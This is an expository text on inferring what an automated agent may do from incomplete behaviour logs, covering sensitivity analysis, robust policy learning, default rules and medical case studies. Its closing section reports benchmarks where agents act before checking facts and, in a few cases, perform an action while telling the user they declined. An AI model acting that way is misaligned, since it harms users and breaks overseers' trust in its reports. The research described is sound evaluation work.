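Negative controls can reveal that a log is missing something, but they often can't measure its influence. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden influence would have to be to change a conclusion, even if the analyst doesn't know what the influence is. The most cautious version places no limit on the influence's strength.

### Bounds that assume nothing

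Suppose the server company wants to know how often it would lose data if engineers forced a restart in every incident. They forced one in 1,040 incidents and lost data in 26 of them. In the other 98,960 they did something else, and a forced restart might have lost data in anywhere from none to all of them. So the total could be anywhere from 26 to 98,986 losses, a rate between about 0.03% and 99%.

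The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives them by splitting the unknown rate into two parts:

$$P(Y(a)=1) = P(Y=1 \mid A=a)\,P(A=a) + P(Y(a)=1 \mid A \ne a)\,P(A \ne a)$$

The log contains every term except $P(Y(a)=1 \mid A \ne a)$, the loss rate that action $a$ would have had where people did something else. Setting this rate to 0 gives the lower bound, and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound. The bounds are $1 - P(A=a)$ apart, and *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) notes that this holds for any number of possible actions.

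For ordinary restarts, which engineers chose in almost 97% of incidents, the bounds are 1.9% and 5.1%. For deleting the standby copy they are 0% and 100%. The method is therefore informative about what people nearly always do and almost useless for what they rarely do, which is where a learner looks for prohibitions. (The bounds on unsupported treatments in the hospital benchmark followed the same logic.)

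Comparing two options is harder still, because *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) shows that the bounds on the difference between two risks are always exactly 100 percentage points apart. For example, always forcing a restart could lower the loss rate by as much as 3 points or raise it by as much as 97, compared with never forcing one. This range always includes zero, so without further assumptions one can never establish from a log that one action is more harmful than another.

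It is plausible that engineers forced restarts where doing so was relatively safe. The loss rate elsewhere would then be at least the recorded 2.5%, which raises the lower bound from 0.03% to 2.5%. The upper bound stays at 99% unless the analyst also assumes a limit on how much the hidden circumstance can matter.

### The E-value

In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer, even if smoking was harmless. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues responded in 1959 by calculating how strong such a gene would have to be. Peng Ding's textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), presents a modern version of the calculation, which uses two ratios:

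- $RR_{AU}$ is how many times as common the hidden circumstance is among people who took the action as among those who didn't.
- $RR_{UY}$ is how many times the hidden circumstance multiplies the risk of the outcome.

If the action has no effect, the apparent risk ratio can't be larger than

$$B = \frac{RR_{AU} \times RR_{UY}}{RR_{AU} + RR_{UY} - 1}$$

In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Ding reduced this to a single number, the E-value. It is the strength that both ratios would need, if they were equal, to explain away an apparent ratio $RR$:

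$$\text{E-value} = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In data from 1958, lung cancer was 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which gives an E-value of 20.95. To explain the whole difference, the gene Fisher proposed would have to be about 21 times as common in smokers and multiply the risk of lung cancer by about 21. Either number could be smaller if the other were larger, but neither could be below 10.73.

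At the second invented company, failover looked 9.2 times as dangerous as the alternatives, so its E-value is about 18. The unrecorded severity of incidents could explain all of this apparent danger. Severe incidents were 18.6 times as common among failovers as among other incidents, and when failover wasn't used, severity multiplied the loss rate by 60. This makes $B$ about 14, which is above 9.2.

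*Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) points out that a $B$ smaller than the apparent ratio rules out the hidden circumstance as the whole explanation, but a larger $B$ shows only that it could be. Here the full records settle the matter by showing that failover actually reduced losses by about a quarter.

An analyst who had never heard of severity might well have trusted the original result. Kabata and Imai (2025), in *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data*, cite a review of medical research which found that associations stronger than 3 are rare once researchers have adjusted for recorded differences. By that standard an E-value of 18 looks very reassuring. But severity was the engineers' main reason for using failover, and they were 100 times as likely to use it in severe incidents as in mild ones. Medical experience with leftover influences is a poor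 guide to a log that omits the main reason for a decision. (The stroke study's E-value, also about 18, was misleading for a different reason.)

### When the hidden circumstance masks a harm

Forced restarts at the first company looked only 1.25 times as dangerous as ordinary ones, which gives an E-value of 1.8. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.85 to 1.83. Because the interval includes 1, its E-value is 1 under the convention in *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018), meaning that no hidden influence is needed to explain the result. An analyst would probably report weak evidence of a slight harm.

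The true ratio is about 16. The usual E-value does not reveal this because it measures how easily a harmless action could look harmful, which is the right calculation for assessing the risk of a false prohibition. To assess the risk of a false permission, the analyst needs to know how easily a harmful action could look nearly harmless.

Kabata and Imai give a formula that works for this purpose. Let $RR_{\text{true}}$ be the ratio that might be hidden and $RR_{\text{obs}}$ the smaller one in the log:

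$$\kappa = \frac{RR_{\text{true}}}{RR_{\text{obs}}}, \qquad \text{E-value} = \kappa + \sqrt{\kappa(\kappa-1)}$$

For forced restarts, $\kappa$ is 16/1.25 = 12.8 and the E-value is about 25. Servers without a fresh backup were about 21 times as common among ordinary restarts as among forced ones (82% against 3.8%), and having no backup multiplied the loss rate of a forced restart by 40. Together these ratios give the missing backups a $B$ of about 14, which exceeds the required 12.8 even though one of the ratios is below 25.

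Nobody would try 16 without first seeing the backup records. In practice, the company could start from the smallest harm that would justify a prohibition. If it would forbid any action that doubles the risk of data loss, $\kappa$ is 2/1.25 = 1.6 and the E-value is 2.6. Using the upper end of the interval, 1.83, instead of 1.25 lowers the E-value to 1.4. A fairly weak hidden circumstance could therefore conceal a harm large enough to forbid.

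Kabata and Imai developed the formula for studies meant to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an old one. In one such study, patients whose cancer treatment began 29 to 56 days after diagnosis died at 0.95 times the rate of patients treated sooner (95% interval 0.89 to 1.00). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a ratio of up to 1.10. The E-value for the upper end of the interval was only 1.34, so modest differences between the two groups could have hidden an unacceptable effect of waiting.

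A study of kidney transplants from donors with HIV had a higher E-value, 2.78, but it had set its limit at a ratio of 3.0. A high E-value is easy to get when the limit allows a threefold increase in harm. Kabata and Imai also warn about this and recommend justifying the limit on clinical grounds beforehand.

Critics object that the E-value is just another way to write the apparent ratio, and that people may calculate it automatically instead of thinking about what might be missing. Both objections seem fair. The E-value also doesn't cover mistakes in the log or a misplaced time zero, and it can't be calculated for deleting the standby copy, which has no apparent ratio.

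### Limiting how far hidden context can shift a choice

An E-value tests one comparison at a time, whereas a learner has to choose among several actions. For this, researchers often use the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It limits how far the hidden circumstance $u$ can shift the odds that people take an action:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a \mid s,u)\big)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a \mid s)\big)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

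If $\Gamma$ is 1, the hidden circumstance has no influence on the choice, and if it is 2, the circumstance can at most double or halve the odds. Engineers forced a restart in 1.04% of all incidents, but in 5% of those with a fresh backup and 0.05% of those without. The odds of a forced restart were therefore about 5 times the odds across all incidents when there was a fresh backup and about one twenty-first of them when there wasn't, so the true $\Gamma$ for forced restarts is 21. Unlike the E-value, the model puts no limit on how strongly the hidden circumstance affects the outcome.

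Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use a formula for the worst average outcome that a given $\Gamma$ allows. The formula is sharp, which means that no tighter bound would be valid. For a yes-or-no outcome with a recorded rate $r$ of at most $1/(1+\Gamma)$, it reduces to

$$r\,\big[\pi_b(a) + \Gamma\,(1-\pi_b(a))\big]$$

The table applies it to the server log. Each figure is the highest possible loss rate if engineers took that action in every incident.

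| Limit on hidden context | Ordinary restart | Snapshot restore | Forced restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Gamma = 1$ (none) | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| $\Gamma = 2$ | 2.1% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| $\Gamma = 5$ | 2.3% | 5.7% | 12.4% |
| $\Gamma = 21$ | 3.2% | 23.8% | 52.0% |
| No limit | 5.1% | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| True rate | 1.9% to 2.3% | 4.2% | 32.2% |

A learner that ignores hidden context would restore a snapshot in every incident and lose about twice as much data as it would with ordinary restarts. A learner that chooses the action with the lowest worst-case rate would switch to ordinary restarts once $\Gamma$ reached about 1.8. The switch would be right, even though that value greatly underestimates the true influence of the backups.

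That success depends partly on luck, because the method favours common actions. The factor $1-\pi_b(a)$ makes the worst case grow quickly for a rare action and slowly for a common one, whether or not the rare action is dangerous. At the second company, where the true $\Gamma$ for failover is about 19, the loss rate with failover in every incident could be from 1.0% to 95%. The true rate is about 1.5%, which is lower than the rate from never using failover. A learner based only on the worst case of 95% would avoid failover.

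The model also can't account for harms that haven't happened yet. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) explains that the model essentially treats the missing outcomes as a reweighted version of the recorded ones. Suppose engineers took some action 50 times and never lost data. Reweighting 50 harmless results can only produce more harmless results, so the worst-case loss rate is zero for every finite $\Gamma$. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as about 6%, even before considering hidden context.

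### Policies that prepare for the worst case

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, introduced the use of this model to learn policies. Their method starts with the usual weight for each record, $W = 1/\pi_b(a \mid s)$. Hidden context makes the true weight uncertain, but only within a range:

$$1 + \frac{W-1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; W_{\text{true}} \;\le\; 1 + \Gamma\,(W-1)$$

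In the server log, each forced restart has a usual weight of about 96. With $\Gamma$ at 21, the correct weight could be anywhere from 5.5 to 2,000, a range that includes the actual values of 20 and 2,000.

For each candidate policy, the algorithm finds the weights that make the policy look worst compared with a baseline, such as current medical practice. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result. Keeping the baseline always gives a difference of zero, so the algorithm departs from it only if the improvement holds under every permitted set of weights. Kallus and Zhou prove that, with enough data, the learned policy will do no worse than the baseline. The proof requires $\Gamma$ to be large enough and every action to have some minimum probability in every situation, so it doesn't cover an action like deleting the standby copy.

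They tested the method on hormone therapy. They learned whom to treat from records of 48,458 women in the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, then checked the result on data from 13,594 women in the randomised trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial benefit from treatment, whose size they varied. When the benefit was moderate, ordinary methods learned policies that were worse than treating nobody, while the robust method found a policy that was better. When the benefit was large enough that nearly everyone should have been treated, the robust method did worse than an ordinary one because it treated too few women.

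Hess and colleagues compared their newer method with Kallus and Zhou's on simulated data, where they could control the strength of the hidden influence. The table shows how much better each learned policy did than choosing treatments at random.

| True $\Gamma$ | Ordinary method | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
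| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

When the hidden influence was weak, caution slightly worsened results and the ordinary method did best. When it was stronger, the ordinary method lost nearly all its advantage over chance, while the newer robust method kept much more. But Hess and colleagues gave both robust methods the true value of $\Gamma$, which nobody knows in practice. When they fixed the true value at 7 and tried settings from 1 to 100, their method still beat the ordinary one at 100, while Kallus and Zhou's method quickly returned to its baseline as the setting rose. This test counts that as a failure, though a company might be happy for an agent to fall back on current practice when the evidence is weak.

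Hess and colleagues also used a randomised stroke trial with four treatments. They created a hidden influence by removing 60% of the untreated patients with high blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with low blood pressure, then deleting the blood pressure column. With $\Gamma$ set to 24, their method learned the best policy of those compared. If the four treatments were equally common, removing those patients would shift the odds by a factor of only about two, or three at most. The best setting was therefore not an estimate of the hidden influence, and they could identify it only because they had randomised data to check against.

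These experiments concern policies for choosing treatments, so using the model to decide which actions a machine must never take would be an extension by analogy. It would work only for learners that use outcomes, because a learner that relies on the absence of an action has no loss rate to adjust. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) extends the model to sequences of decisions by applying the same limit on the odds at every step.

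### Choosing the limit

We can't determine $\Gamma$ from the log. Engineers who paid no attention to backups could have produced the same 1,040 forced restarts, with the same 26 losses, and $\Gamma$ would then be 1 instead of 21. With a longer log we could estimate the 1.04% more precisely, but we still couldn't tell whether the engineers had paid attention to backups.

An analyst can avoid choosing a value by reporting the smallest $\Gamma$ that would change the conclusion. For the choice between snapshot restores and ordinary restarts, that value was 1.8. Someone still has to judge whether a hidden influence of that size is plausible.

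Kallus and Zhou suggest using recorded variables as a benchmark. The analyst leaves out one variable at a time and measures how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, leaving out most variables changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, although age and a few others changed them more. If nothing as important as age is missing, a limit of about 1.2 on the effect of hidden variables might be enough. Kallus and Zhou also calculated how policies trained with one limit would perform if the true limit were higher. A policy trained at 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true limit was between 1.1 and 1.2, while one trained at 1.14 remained safe up to 1.2.

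The hormone therapy studies give a reason to doubt this benchmark. Kallus and Zhou report that the observational study suggested a 40–50% reduction in heart disease, which is a risk ratio of 0.5 to 0.6. Even if a hidden circumstance could shift the odds by a factor of 1.25 in either direction, it could raise that ratio by a factor of at most 1.25², or about 1.56. The result would be 0.78 to 0.94, still well below the trial's 1.24. So either an unrecorded variable mattered more than most of the recorded ones, or much of the error came from elsewhere, such as a misplaced time zero, which a larger $\Gamma$ can't correct.

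Recorded variables are a fair benchmark only if they are about as important as the ones left out. Hospitals record a great deal because doctors need it for their decisions, so the unrecorded influences may be weaker. A server log may contain whatever the software could capture automatically. If leaving out the time of day or the type of server changes the odds of a forced restart by a factor of 1.3, we still don't know how much leaving out backups would change them. Leaving out one variable at a time can also understate its importance, because related variables partly take its place.

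*Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* notes that one of the E-value's two ratios measures the association between the hidden circumstance and the action rather than an effect of one on the other. This also makes it harder to set a benchmark for how large a ratio is reasonable.

A little outside information may be more useful than a benchmark. The shift in the odds equals the ratio between a circumstance's frequency among incidents with the action and its frequency among incidents without it. The company could check whether the server had a backup in 100 forced restarts and 100 other incidents chosen at random. It would find about 4 servers without a backup in the first group and 81 in the second, which gives a $\Gamma$ of about 20. This works only for circumstances that somebody has thought to check, and asking engineers what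 they look at before they act would be a sensible way to find them.

A limit that is right for one company may also be wrong for another whose engineers have different habits. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) studies how to learn a policy for one setting from records made in several others. It combines negative controls and other proxies with instruments, rather than using $\Gamma$. An instrument influences which action people choose but affects the outcome in no other way. For example, if the rota assigns engineers at random and some are readier than others to force a restart, which engineer is on duty might serve as an instrument, provided the engineers are otherwise equally skilled.

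With suitable data, this approach can estimate an action's effect in the new setting instead of only a range, and the learner then allows for the uncertainty from limited records. But the analyst must know which causes and effects are the same in both settings. If the second company's engineers also keep backups differently, the analyst has to know that before the first company's log can help.

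## Choosing to forbid, permit or ask when the evidence leaves a range

The server company has to decide what its agent may do even if it never finds out how much the missing context mattered. A simple decision rule compares costs. Let $\Delta$ be the risk of harm that an action adds compared with the usual alternative, $H$ the cost of that harm and $B$ the benefit of the action. The company should forbid the action when

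$$\Delta H > B, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \Delta > \frac{B}{H}$$

Suppose the harm from a data loss is 100 times the benefit of a forced restart. The rule then forbids forcing a restart if doing so raises the chance of data loss by more than 1/100, or one percentage point. In the log, forced restarts lose data 2.5% of the time and ordinary restarts 2.0%, so the rule permits forcing because the difference is only 0.5 points. The true difference, averaged over all incidents, is about 30 points, which is large enough for the rule to forbid it.

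The company can also apply the rule to each circumstance separately. Without a fresh backup, a forced restart loses data 40% of the time and an ordinary one at most 2.4%, so forcing adds at least 37 percentage points. With a fresh backup, a forced restart loses data 1% of the time, so forcing adds at most one point, even if ordinary restarts on such servers never lose data. The rule therefore forbids forced restarts without a fresh backup and permits them with one.

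### When asking is worth the trouble

The estimate from the log is 0.5 points, but chance alone leaves a range from about −0.3 to 1.7 points, which includes the threshold. Hidden context widens the range further. If something unrecorded shifted the odds of a forced restart by a factor of only 1.2, the worst case would exceed one point.

The agent can go ahead if the whole range is below the threshold and should refuse if the whole range is above it. When the range includes the threshold, the agent could ask an engineer or check the missing circumstance itself. Asking takes time, so it isn't always the best choice.

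Let the benefit of a forced restart be 1 and the cost of a data loss 100. Suppose forcing adds no risk with a backup and 38 points without one, so that it is worth 1 in the first case and 1 − 38 = −37 in the second. If the chance of a backup is $q$ and asking costs 0.1, the three choices are worth, on average,

$$\text{permit: } q - 37(1-q), \qquad \text{forbid: } 0, \qquad \text{ask: } q - 0.1$$

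Asking is best when $q$ is between 10% and 99.7%. The agent needs to be nearly certain that there is a backup before it restarts without asking, but only fairly confident that there isn't one before it refuses. If the loss from asking equaled the gain from the restart, asking would never be better than refusing. The calculation assumes that the answer is correct, so it doesn't help to ask an engineer who knows nothing about the backups.

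The log is consistent with any risk from 0% to 100% for deleting the standby copy, so it can't show whether the risk is above or below any threshold. If a loss would cost 10,000 times what the freed disk space is worth, the threshold is 0.01 percentage points, and the company would need about 30,000 harmless deletions to show that the risk was that low. The agent should ask, or refuse if no one is available to answer.

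### Two defaults for actions nobody has assessed

An agent will also encounter actions that no rule covers. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to handle them. The natural liberty principle permits whatever isn't explicitly forbidden, while the residual prohibition principle forbids whatever isn't explicitly permitted.

People may assume that an action the rules don't mention is forbidden or that it is permitted, depending on whether they learned the rules as permissions or prohibitions. Stegall and colleagues told 80 adults about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that contained only two rules. Half of the adults read that mice were allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated whether a mouse could visit the green barn, from 1 (not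 permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 1.93 after the two permissions and 5.74 after the two prohibitions.

*Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018) had predicted this pattern on the assumption that learners expect a teacher to choose informative examples. If mice could go almost anywhere, a helpful teacher would list the exceptions. When people learned one permission and one prohibition, they still tended to assume that other actions were allowed, but less so if an action might do harm. Young children are more cautious at first. In *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), children who learned prohibitions were restrictive about new actions until age five.

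In *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (2017), Gaus and Nichols defend natural liberty as the better default for a society. They argue that open societies constantly meet new circumstances, and that people explore these more effectively if they don't need permission first. They also discuss critics, including Rainer Forst, who appear to worry that this presumption needs its own justification and favours liberty over other claims, such as justice.

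Neither default follows from a behaviour log, because nobody chose its entries to teach a rule. Engineers who restarted a server were fixing it and had no reason to demonstrate every other acceptable action, so a learner shouldn't treat the log as a complete list of permitted actions and forbid everything else. Inferring a default from the examples makes much more sense for a rule book that the company wrote for the agent.

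The decision rule can help choose a default for unlisted actions. Suppose one in 50 always loses data, the rest are harmless, and the agent can't tell them apart. The average added risk is two percentage points, which is above the one-point threshold, so forbidding them is better. If the company could undo most of the damage, so that a loss was only 10 times as large as what an action saves, the threshold would be ten points and permitting them would be better. Gaus and Nichols's argument includes a benefit missing from this calculation, because trying a harmless action once may show that it will be useful for years.

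### Learned dispositions and built-in prohibitions

A company could train an agent to avoid an action or make the action unavailable to it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the two in a mathematical model. In each situation, many copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. People reward one of the choices. The copies that chose it multiply, and the others disappear.

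The learner starts with $\alpha$ imaginary cases in which people rewarded the task and $\beta$ in which they rewarded good conduct, then adds real cases as they occur. In a situation where people never reward the task, the chance that it breaks the rule after $n$ cases is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, this chance falls from 50% at the start to 0.7% after 139 cases, but it never reaches zero. It falls so slowly that the expected total number of violations grows without limit, roughly in proportion to $\log n$. A larger $\beta$ makes the agent more cautious from the start, and an infinite $\beta$ is a built-in prohibition.

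The table shows how each setting performs over 139 cases. In the third column, a single violation by any of 100 copies ends the whole deployment. In the last column, the designer is wrong and people reward the supposedly forbidden action 5% of the time.

| Starting caution | Expected violations by one copy, rule correct | 100 copies avoid any violation, rule correct | 100 copies survive, rule mistaken |
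|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 4.52 | under 0.01% | 92% |
| $\beta = 100$ | 0.87 | under 0.01% | 31% |
| $\beta = 10{,}000$ | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Built-in prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

The settings that protect best against a real danger do worst when the rule is a mistake. But the last column depends on the harsh assumption that a copy disappears if it refuses a rewarded task, so the deployment ends if all 100 refuse. An agent that wrongly refuses to force a restart usually only delays its company's work.

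Later training can also undo a learned disposition. Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that has learned from 100 cases to follow a rule and then enters a test environment that rewards only completed tasks. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the agent becomes as likely to break the rule as to follow it after 100 cases there, but it is more likely than not to break the rule at least once within the first 12. A learner that gives more weight to recent cases can lose its habit much faster. If each new case moves it a tenth of the way towards what people just rewarded, it reaches even odds within seven cases, however long it had followed the rule before.

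Small neural networks behaved similarly. Networks that kept retraining on their whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 test cases per situation. Networks trained to make the same predictions from only the newest case broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 test cases per situation. These networks are far simpler than language models, and Brennan and colleagues don't claim that the same mechanism governs deployed models.

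They recommend a strong starting bias or a prohibition where people have established the right conduct and violations are seriously harmful. They recommend learning where human judgments are uncertain or may change. If a single violation would end the deployment, only a hard prohibition guarantees that none will occur. They also advise making prohibitions specific to a situation, and this advice fits a rule against forcing restarts without a backup much better than a rule against all forced restarts.

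If refusing a rewarded task is harmful but not fatal, a useful compromise is for the agent to keep estimating how often people would reward the forbidden action, and to refuse every time while the estimate stays below a threshold. The rule is strict, but evidence can still change it. It also resists bad training better, because the number of misleading cases needed to cause a first violation grows in proportion to the amount of the agent's earlier experience rather than to its square root.

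But all these learners have information that a real agent lacks. In the model, a copy that follows the rule and gets no reward can infer that the other choice would have been rewarded. An engineer who does a normal restart of a server doesn't find out what a forced restart would have done.

### How a mistaken prohibition protects itself

Suppose another company tries snapshot restores 50 times, has three losses and bans them. If the true risk is 1.2%, three or more losses in 50 would happen only about 2% of the time, so the company was unlucky. If it had kept restoring snapshots, the recorded rate would probably have fallen towards 1.2%. After the ban, the recorded rate stays at 6% because nobody adds to the record. An action that had three lucky months would stay in use, and later losses would correct the impression. The company can therefore accumulate false prohibitions even if it judges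 each action's early results fairly.

A ban also changes which uses of the action get recorded. If a few engineers get exceptions, they probably get them for unusual servers, so the results may be a poor guide to ordinary servers. To find out whether the ban was still right, the company would have to test the action deliberately, ideally in a random sample of low-risk incidents.

#### Beta-blockers in heart failure

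For many years, doctors considered beta-blockers dangerous for people with heart failure. The drugs slow the heart and weaken its contractions, and a failing heart seemed to need all the stimulation it could get. Because doctors withheld the drugs, they had few treated patients whose outcomes could show that they were wrong. In 1975 Waagstein and colleagues in Gothenburg reported improvement in seven patients with advanced disease of the heart muscle who took beta-blockers. Such a small study, without a randomised comparison group, couldn't settle whether the drugs were dangerous, but it gave researchers a reason to test the rule against using them.

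The decisive evidence came from large randomised trials in the 1990s. In CIBIS-II, published in 1999, 2,647 patients with heart failure received either the beta-blocker bisoprolol or a placebo on top of their usual treatment. Over an average of 1.3 years, 11.8% died on bisoprolol and 17.3% on the placebo. For patients like these, following the old rule had meant more than five extra deaths per 100 over a similar period.

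The old worry had some basis. Doctors start the drug at a very low dose and raise it slowly, and they generally avoid starting it while a patient is acutely unstable. The rule against the drug became a rule about when and how to start it, but a log with a single column for "beta-blocker" would not show that difference.

#### Metformin in kidney disease

Metformin lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. A related drug, phenformin, left the American market in the 1970s because it could cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The kidneys remove metformin from the body, so doctors feared the same problem in patients with kidney disease, and its American label ruled out prescribing it even when kidney function was only moderately reduced.

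A Cochrane review by Salpeter and colleagues (2010) combined 347 studies and found no cases of lactic acidosis in 70,490 patient-years on metformin. By the rule of three, the rate was unlikely to be above 4.3 per 100,000 patient-years. This was reassuring about metformin in general, but less so for patients with poor kidney function, who accounted for only some of those patient-years.

More direct evidence existed because many doctors had not followed the rule. Inzucchi and colleagues (2014) reviewed research on metformin and kidney disease and found that up to one in four people with type 2 diabetes received the drug despite guidelines advising against it. Most reports did not link this use to more lactic acidosis. But doctors may have given the drug to their healthier patients, and nobody had run a randomised trial in people with severely reduced kidney function.

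In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed the rule. It based the new limits on the estimated filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys clean the blood, which is usually above 90 in healthy young adults. The drug remained forbidden below 30, and the agency advised against starting it between 30 and 45. These limits roughly match where the evidence was strong and where it was lacking.

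#### Isotretinoin in pregnancy

A rule can also be right when there is hardly any evidence from human outcomes to support it. Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, went on sale in the United States in 1982 with a warning not to use it in pregnancy, because it had caused birth defects in animals. A learner with only prescription records would have seen that doctors avoided prescribing it to pregnant women, but would have had no outcomes to explain why.

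Some women took isotretinoin during pregnancy anyway, mostly because they didn't know they were pregnant. Lammer and colleagues (1985), in *Retinoic Acid Embryopathy*, studied 154 such pregnancies. Reports like these tend to over-represent bad outcomes, since doctors are more likely to report an exposure after seeing a malformed baby. The researchers therefore looked separately at 36 pregnancies they had followed since before the outcome was known. Eight ended in miscarriage, 23 in babies without major malformations and five in babies with them. Certain major malformations were about 26 times as common as expected.

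A sample of 28 births, with five malformed babies, is small, but the decision was clear. A patient can usually postpone acne treatment, while the harm to a child is severe and permanent, so even a small added risk would justify the ban. Refusing a patient beta-blockers could itself be fatal, so banning them needed much better evidence than an argument about how the heart works.

All three warnings could equally produce gaps in medical records. They differed in the evidence from other sources, such as animal studies, trials and the results of breaking the rule.

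### Evidence that doesn't require the forbidden action

The server company has several sources of its own and could start with written rules, especially those that include reasons. "Do not delete the standby copy" forbids the action everywhere. If the rule is followed by a reason, such as "because it may be the only intact copy while the main one is failing", the agent has a condition to check and engineers have a claim they can test. But written rules can be out of date, and people may keep following one long after the original problem has gone.

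Reports of near misses could also reveal dangers that don't appear in the logs. An engineer might type the delete command, then notice before running it that the main copy is damaged. The log would show only an ordinary restart, whereas the report would identify both the tempting action and the circumstance that made it dangerous. But engineers choose which near misses to report, so the company can't use these reports to calculate how often deletion would go wrong.

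It could also delete standby copies in a simulator or on an isolated duplicate of its system. This would reveal problems that the simulator can reproduce, such as a command that removes the backups along with the copy. It wouldn't reveal a fault that the simulator's designers left out, however many times the test was repeated.

#### Choosing the most informative question

Existing records often contain many examples of the same easy case. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a learner that chooses where to request the next demonstration. For example, a robot might have to infer the shape of an invisible obstacle from the paths an expert takes around it. It can learn part of the boundary from a path that bends tightly around a corner, but almost nothing from one across open floor.

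Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It finds the points where the expert's paths seem to press against a limit, using the same optimality conditions as Counterfactual KKT.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to those points. This statistical model gives an estimate of the constraint everywhere and a measure of how uncertain each estimate is.
3. It draws several plausible constraints from the model and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each.
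4. It picks a start and a goal for which the expert's best path would probably touch the boundary near that point, then asks for a demonstration.

If $\hat g_p$ is one plausible constraint, whose boundary lies where $\hat g_p = 0$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the data so far, the third step solves

$$\kappa_p = \arg\max_{\kappa}\; \mathrm{Var}\big[g(\kappa) \mid \mathcal{D}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat g_p(\kappa) = 0$$

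where $\kappa$ is a position and $g$ is the unknown constraint.

Qiu and colleagues tested this method on simulated vehicles and drones and on a real robot arm with seven joints. The method recovered the constraints more accurately than one that chose starts and goals at random. On the robot arm, it produced fewer false prohibitions and false permissions. The expert never had to break the rule. However, the method assumes that the expert takes a locally best path and that the learner knows what the expert is trying to minimise.

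Nobody seems to have tested this kind of query on workplace prohibitions, but the company could use it in an interview. Suppose it can't tell whether engineers believe "never delete the standby copy" or "never delete it while the main copy is failing". Asking about a server with a failing main copy would be useless, because both rules forbid deletion there. It should ask what they would do on a healthy server with a verified backup and a disk that will be full in ten minutes, because their answers could distinguish the two rules.

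### Whether agents check before they act

A conditional rule protects a server only if the agent checks the condition. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents discover limits that the user never mentions. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space. A sensible agent would leave active projects alone and check that a file has a backup before deleting it.

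Sixteen models each attempted 205 simulated phone tasks. A model passed a task only if it met every requirement, including the unstated ones. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3%. On the 56 tasks with a risk of severe and irreversible harm, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, passing 50.0%. A common failure was to act on the initial information without looking for more.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so these figures don't show how often agents fail at ordinary work. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, though asking would often have been the best response.

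In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents ask or refuse. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks, changing one detail between the two versions in each pair. The agent should act in one version and stop in the other because of a missing fact, a contradiction, a broken tool or a newly discovered danger. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always refuses scores zero.

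The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models succeeded in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. When the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it. Models were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only required a report. In a few cases, an agent carried out the action and then told the user it had declined.

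Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%), yet its score on pairs was almost the same as Gemini's. A company whose threshold for harm is very low might prefer Claude, which is one reason to report the two kinds of error separately.

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 656 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and computer operations. In 86 of them, the agent only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, be blocked or wait. In the others, it had to gather the facts itself with software tools before acting. An agent didn't succeed if it refused without investigating, or if it took the correct action before establishing the necessary facts.

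| Type of task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a proposed action | 97.7% | Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 |
| Investigate, then take no action | 72.6% | Qwen3.8-Flash |
| Investigate, then take one action | 61.1% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| All 656 tasks | 67.2% | Claude Opus 5 |

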